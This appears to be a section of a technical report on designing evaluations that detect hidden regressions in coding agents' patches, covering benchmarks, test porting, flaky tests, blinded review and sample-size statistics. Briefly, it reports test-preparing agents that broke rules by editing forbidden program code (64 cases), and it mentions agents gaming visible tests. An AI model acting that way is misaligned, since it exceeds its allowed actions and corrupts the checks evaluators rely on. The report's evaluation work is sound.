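Most of these results describe agents from 2025. The comparison by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues ends on 28 June 2025, about six weeks after OpenAI released Codex as a coding agent. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues stopped collecting data in November 2025. Liu and colleagues have the newest data, covering commits up to March 2026, about half of them from the last three months of that period. Newer agents solve harder tasks, so people may trust them with riskier changes, and their regression rate could have risen or fallen.

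None of the studies isolates the effect of reinforcement learning, because they examine only finished products such as Devin or Copilot. Even a perfectly measured difference between agents and people would not show whether reinforcement learning increased regressions, reduced them or left them unchanged.

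## How to design an evaluation for hidden regressions

Tracing studies depend on someone noticing the damage and fixing it later, so they provide little evidence about regressions nobody has found. An evaluator can learn more by running the code. The basic design is to give a model coding tasks, keep the patches that pass the visible tests, and run held-out tests on them to check behaviour that worked before. Most of the steps below come from published work, some are new proposals, and the combination is untested.

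| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Report regressions per passing patch and per attempt | Proposal |
| Collect real regressions, with tests that expose them | Published |
| Run those tests on an agent's earlier patch | Published way of moving tests, new use |
| Check the tests on known versions and repeat the runs | Published, except for the rule on human patches |
| Have reviewers judge failures without knowing the author | Published |
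| Estimate how many regressions the tests miss | Proposal |
| Compare a model before and after reinforcement learning | Proposal |
| Calculate the sample size | Standard statistics |
| Follow merged code for a fixed period | Published, with an extra test run |
| Report the evidence behind each verdict | Published, adapted to regressions |

### Two regression rates

The main quantity is the share of patches passing the visible tests that contain a hidden regression. Suppose a model makes $N$ attempts, $V$ of them pass the visible tests, and $H$ of those contain a hidden regression. Then

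$$\text{conditional rate} = \frac{H}{V}, \qquad \text{overall rate} = \frac{H}{N} = \frac{V}{N} \times \frac{H}{V}.$$

Both rates are necessary because training can move them in opposite directions:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Passing patches | 500 | 800 |
| Passing patches with a hidden regression | 50 | 64 |
| Conditional rate | 10% | 8% |
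| Overall rate | 5% | 6.4% |

In this example, a passing patch from the trained model is less likely to cause a regression, but a team that merges every passing patch gets 14 more regressions from the same 1,000 tasks than it did before training. The team can use the conditional rate to decide whether to trust a particular patch and the overall rate to decide how much work to give the model.

Attempts that end without a patch belong in the denominator of the overall rate. For example, the rise in TDAD's patch-level rate disappears if empty patches count, because patches broke a test on 25% of all 100 tasks with the tool and 26% without it. Alonso and colleagues report that the agent was more likely to submit no patch when the tool's list of tests indicated a risk. That may be sensible, but it makes the patches submitted with the tool hard to compare with those submitted without it.

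### Collecting real regressions

The held-out tests should cover behaviour that programmers actually break. Artificial faults tend to be too simple, though they are easier to create. *CoREBench* (Böhme and Roychoudhury, 2014) compared 70 real regressions with the planted errors in two popular test collections. Changing a single statement was enough to repair more than 42% of the planted errors but only 8% of the real ones.

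The 70 regressions come from four widely used C projects: Make, Grep, Findutils and Coreutils. Böhme and Roychoudhury collected them as follows:

1. They searched each project's 1,000 most recent commits for words such as "regression", "introduced" and "broken".
2. For each fix, they took a test from the fix itself or from the bug report, and checked that it failed before the fix and passed after it.
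3. They ran `git bisect` with that test to find the commit that introduced the regression.

Each test passes just before the bug-introducing commit, fails just after it, still fails just before the fix, and passes after it. The collection excludes regressions that no test could reproduce, including some that depended on timing, so it probably contains too few timing-dependent regressions.

The *CoREBench* website reports that about a third of the regressions came from changes to speed, memory use, interfaces and the like, not to what the program was supposed to do. An evaluation with only bug-fixing tasks would miss these regressions, so the tasks should also include restructuring code and making it faster.

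*RegMiner* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2021) automates the search for regressions in Java projects. It finds commits that add a test which fails before the commit and passes after it, then ranks these fixes by how likely they are to repair a regression. The score is the chance that at least one earlier change to the feature's code broke the feature, which is $1-(1-p)^N$ for $N$ changes that each have a probability $p$ of breaking it.

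The full version also gives more weight to functions that few other tests use. RegMiner starts with the most promising fixes and tries each test on earlier commits until it finds one where the test fails but passes on the version just before it. If an old version does not build, RegMiner moves away from it in increasingly large steps until it finds one that does.

In eight weeks, RegMiner found 1,035 regressions in 147 projects. On a prepared set of 50 regressions and 50 other bugs, it reported no false regressions but found only 28 of the 50 regressions. Unsupported project configurations caused 16 of the 22 misses. Such misses are acceptable when building held-out tests, because each one means one fewer potential test, while a false regression may lower every agent's score.

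Two graduate students examined 90 of the mined regressions and confirmed 89. The exception involved a library that reads web pages, where a test checked that special characters in a link stayed unchanged. An old version passed only because it had no code for handling such characters, so a test can pass on old code even if the feature didn't exist. The functions this test ran in the two versions barely overlapped. Low overlap is a reason to read a test but not to reject it, since 29 of the 30 regressions sampled for low overlap were genuine.

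Existing bug collections are useful for trying out the method but less useful for testing current models. *From Empirical Evaluation to Context-Aware Enhancement* (2025) notes that CoREBench's bugs are from before 2017 and hard to reproduce. Models may also have seen the fixes in training, so it is better to collect bugs from recent or private projects.

### Running a later test on an earlier patch

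Suppose the shop's developers report in January that `parse_price("1,200")` crashes. In June, somebody breaks the tags while making an unrelated change, and in July a developer repairs them and adds this test:

```python
def test_tags():
    assert parse_tags("red,blue") == ["red", "blue"]
```

An evaluator gives an agent the January task and the January code, then runs the July test on the agent's patch. The test passes on the unpatched January code because the tags worked then. It fails on the patch that removes commas inside `clean`, so that patch contains a hidden regression. The test did not exist in January, so the agent could not find it in the repository.

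The test must pass on the code that the agent starts from, whereas many benchmarks need tests that fail on it. *SWE-sweep* (Lieret, Ma and colleagues, 2026) also carries tests from later fixes back to an older commit, but it asks agents to find bugs that are already there, so its tests must fail on the old code. It uses SZZ tracing to estimate when each bug existed, then runs the tests to check. A regression evaluation can also use tracing to suggest which tests to try, but must run them to confirm that the behaviour worked.

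A test written for a later version of a program often needs adapting before it can run on an earlier one. A helper file may be missing, or a library's interface may have changed. In *From Software History to Executable Regression Tasks*, Shi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) let agents adapt supporting files, such as test data and settings, but not the test's inputs or expected results. The agents also may not copy or edit any of the program's own code, because that could bring in part of the later fix. A separate program then repeats the setup and the test in a new container.

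Shi and colleagues started with 522 pairs of bug-introducing and bug-fixing commits from 11 Python projects and kept 172:

| Reason for exclusion | Pairs |
|---|---|
| No test failed on the bug-introducing version | 141 |
| The agent broke the rules, for example by editing the program | 64 |
| The environment or the test run did not work | 62 |
| Tests failed on the fixed version | 48 |
| The evidence did not link the two commits | 35 |

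The automated steps cost about $1 for each pair they kept. The 64 rule violations show that someone has to check the agents that prepare the tests as well as the agents under evaluation. Shi and colleagues did not require the test to pass on the version before the bug-introducing commit. A regression evaluation needs that extra run to confirm that the feature once worked.

In SWE-sweep, most fixes and tests did not fit the older code. Agents tried to adapt 24,268 of them, and only 7.4% passed every later check and entered the benchmark. A regression evaluation may keep a larger share because it needs to adapt only the test, but an evaluator should still expect to discard most candidates.

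An evaluation can also give the agent the task a person was doing when they caused the June regression. The agent starts from the code just before that change, and the July test shows whether it makes the same mistake. These tasks are informative because a person is known to have failed them, but they need a separate failure rate. They were selected because the human patch failed, so an agent's 40% failure rate on them would not show that it is safer than people.

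### Checking the tests

Every held-out test should meet these conditions before it counts against an agent:

| Version | Expected result | If the result differs |
|---|---|---|
| Original code | Pass in every run | Discard the test for this task |
| Human reference patch | Usually pass | Have reviewers find out why |
| Version with the known regression | Fail | Discard the test |
| Version after the later fix | Pass | Discard the test |

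Many benchmarks discard any test that the human patch fails. Cuadron and Gupta, for example, released a chain only if the developers' patches passed every hidden test at every stage. This protects agents from unfair tests, but it also makes the human regression rate zero by construction. If the evaluation uses the human patch as a baseline, reviewers should look at each test the patch fails and decide whether the developer changed the behaviour on purpose or broke it. They should drop the test for that task if the change was intended, and otherwise keep it and count the failure against the human patch.

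The test should also be fair to someone who has only the repository and the task. Lieret and colleagues had an agent search the repository for evidence supporting every result that a test required. The agent flagged about 12% of the bugs that had passed an earlier check as possibly lacking such evidence. The researchers treat this figure as an upper limit, because the agent may have missed some evidence.

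They also ran each test 10 times and discarded any that did not pass every time. This removes very unreliable tests but often misses mildly unreliable ones. A test that fails at random 5% of the time still has a 60% chance of passing 10 runs in a row. If it stays in the suite and runs once on each patch, it will produce a false regression for about one patch in 20. Requiring three failures in a row, as in bisection, reduces this to about one in 8,000.

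PatchDiff's 20-run rule is looser because, as Wu and colleagues point out, it requires consistent results only on the version where the test passes. The test that fails 5% of the time would pass all 20 runs on the original code and fail at least once on an unchanged copy in 23% of comparisons. But the looser rule is better at catching regressions that appear only occasionally. A reasonable compromise is to take any test that fails in only some of the three runs, run it many more times on both versions, and then send it to reviewers.

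### Reviewing the failures

Some of the remaining failures will come from changes the task allowed, so at least two reviewers should judge each failure independently. They need the task, the relevant documentation, the test, and the program's behaviour before and after the patch. They should not know whether a person or a model wrote the patch. Comments and formatting can reveal who wrote it, so it helps to show reviewers the program's behaviour before they see the code.

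The possible verdicts are "regression", "permitted change", "faulty test" and "uncertain". Shi and colleagues had two students independently check the causes of the bugs they studied, then settle disagreements by discussion. A third reviewer would be safer for the cases that decide the result, since discussion tends to favour the more confident person. The same reviewers can record, as a separate verdict, whether the agent gamed the visible tests.

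### Estimating what the tests miss

Tests written later cover only behaviour that somebody broke, noticed and repaired. Patches that pass them all may still contain other regressions, so the rate measured after review is normally a lower bound.

The evaluator can use the collected regressions to estimate how many regressions the held-out tests miss. For each known regression, the evaluator sets aside the test that developers wrote for it and runs the remaining held-out tests on the broken version. Suppose the remaining tests catch 40 out of 100 regressions. If they catch the same share of agents' regressions, an observed regression rate of 4% suggests a true rate of about 10%.

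This estimate depends on the assumption that agents break the same sorts of things as people, which nobody has established. Reviewers can make a second estimate without this assumption by reading a random sample of patches that passed every held-out test, though they will miss some regressions too. If the two estimates are far apart, the evaluator should report both rather than choose one.

### Comparing models and people

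The evaluator can measure the effect of reinforcement learning with the three-version comparison described in the section on that subject. Developers must not use the held-out tests to make decisions about training, including the choice between saved versions of a model. If they run them on ten versions and release the best one, those tests have become visible tests, and the final measurement needs new ones.

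For later tests from public projects, the date of the original fix matters as well as the date of the test. A model whose training data ended in March cannot have seen a test that developers wrote in July, but if the task starts from much older code, it may have seen the fix. Writing new requests for an old version of a project avoids this problem, although someone then has to write and check a reference patch for each request.

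The fairest human baseline is people's unreviewed work on the same tasks (see the section on software history). Merged reference patches are a useful second baseline, because they show what gets through the project's normal process. If paying programmers to do every task is too expensive, they can do a random subset. For existing pull requests, the developer's first submitted version is a cheaper substitute, if the hosting site still has it.

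### How many patches are enough

Hidden regressions are fairly rare, so small evaluations can't tell whether two rates differ. Suppose the true rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$. If the patches are independent, the number needed in each group is about

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

Here $z_{\alpha/2}=1.96$ for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and $z_\beta=0.84$ for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For rates of 4% and 2.5%,

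$$n = \frac{7.85 \times (0.0384+0.0244)}{0.015^2} \approx 2{,}190.$$

These rates are realistic. They are close to the 3.68% and 2.34% of merged pull requests that needed a fix in the study by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, although those fixes were not all for regressions.

The 2,190 patches must all have passed the visible tests, so a model that passes them half the time has to make about 4,380 attempts. Weak held-out tests also raise the number of patches needed. If they catch only half of the regressions, the observed rates fall to 2% and 1.25%, and each group needs about 4,460 passing patches.

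Patches from the same project are also not independent, since some projects are easier to break than others. With $m$ patches per project and a correlation of $\rho$ between them, the evaluator should multiply $n$ by

$$1+(m-1)\rho.$$

With ten patches per project and a correlation of 0.05 between patches from the same project, the required sample grows by a factor of 1.45, to about 3,175 patches from 318 projects in each group. Adding more tasks from the same few projects helps much less than adding projects. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from 12 projects. Even if they were spread evenly, a correlation of 0.05 would mean they provide only as much information as about 165 independent tasks.

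Giving both versions of a model the same tasks can reduce the number considerably. Let $b$ be the share of tasks on which only the first version causes a regression, and $c$ the share on which only the second does. The number of tasks is then about

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2\,\big[b+c-(b-c)^2\big]}{(b-c)^2}.$$

Suppose both versions cause a regression on 1.5% of the tasks, the first alone on another 2.5%, and the second alone on another 1%. The rates are still 4% and 2.5%, but about 1,210 tasks are enough. If the two versions' regressions were independent, the formula would give 2,190 tasks again, so pairing helps only to the extent that both versions tend to fail on the same tasks. Pairing also cancels out many of the differences between projects, which makes the multiplier of 1.45 too cautious for a paired design.

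For the conditional rate, a pair counts only if both patches pass the visible tests. If that happens on 45% of tasks, the evaluator needs about 2,700 tasks to get 1,210 usable pairs. The results apply only to tasks that both versions can solve, so the evaluator should report the rate on newly solved tasks separately.

Repeated attempts at a task make the estimate for it more precise but do not replace additional tasks. Cuadron and Gupta ran eight attempts on each of their 280 chains and calculated their intervals by resampling whole repositories. Lieret and colleagues did the same for one of their comparisons. The computer draws repositories at random, with repeats allowed, until it has as many as the original sample, then recalculates the rate. It repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. Resampling single patches rather than whole repositories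 would make the interval too narrow.

### Following merged code

Held-out tests can only check behaviour that somebody thought to test. Following merged changes can reveal other damage, and it also measures what remains after review. The procedure below extends the one that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues used:

1. Record who wrote each change at the time of the merge, to avoid having to guess later.
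2. Follow every change for the same period.
3. Look for later fixes to the same behaviour, including direct commits and fixes by the original agent.
4. Have someone who does not know the author confirm that each fix repairs that particular change.
5. Run the fix's test on the versions just before and just after the merge. If it passes before and fails after, the change caused a regression.

The last step is an addition. If the fix came without a test, someone has to write one.

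Thirty days is too short a follow-up period for detecting hidden regressions. According to the CoREBench website, developers fixed 12% of its regressions within a week, but half went uncorrected for more than nine months and some for up to 8.5 years. One year is a more reasonable minimum, although it will still miss many. These regressions are from mature command-line tools, and those introduced by agents might take more or less time to discover.

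Waiting a year for every result is impractical when models change every few months. The evaluator can publish earlier estimates with a Kaplan–Meier curve, which Takerngsaksiri and colleagues also used. At each point, the curve uses only the changes followed for at least that long, so a recent merge doesn't count as bug-free just because it is new. The curve can show the regression rate after 30, 90 and 180 days while follow-up continues.

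### What to report

Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts and 800 patches pass the visible tests. Held-out tests fail repeatedly on 80 of these, and reviewers find 52 regressions, 18 permitted changes or faulty tests, and 10 uncertain cases. Depending on how many of the uncertain cases are regressions, the conditional rate is between 6.5% and 7.8% of the patches that passed, and the overall rate is between 5.2% and 6.2% of all attempts, before any correction for missed regressions.

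Wu and colleagues' framework for judging patches, published in November 2026, divides the evidence into five dimensions. They have not yet measured whether different people apply it consistently, but it covers most of the choices that can change a regression rate. The first five items below follow these dimensions, and the last two draw on their proposed minimum record. The details are adapted to hidden regressions:

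- **Test provenance and exposure:** where each test came from, when developers wrote it, when the model's training data ended, and whether any test result influenced training, the choice of model or the choice of patch.
- **Behavioural scope:** which kinds of behaviour the held-out tests cover, how many tests ran for each task, and what share of known regressions they caught.
- **Oracle basis and dependence:** what decided the correct result of each test, whether a model wrote any of the tests, and whether the evaluator discarded tests that the human patch failed.
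- **Execution integrity:** the versions of the code and libraries, the number of repeated runs, the rule for counting a failure, and separate totals for failures, skipped tests, timeouts and crashes of the test system.
- **Label adjudication:** what the reviewers saw, how often they disagreed, how they settled disagreements, and how many cases remain uncertain.
- **Patch production:** the number of attempts per task, the limits on time and cost, and how the system chose the patch it submitted.
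- **Results:** the number of attempts, passing patches and confirmed regressions, both rates with confidence intervals that allow for projects, the number of tests each patch broke, and the cost of testing and review.
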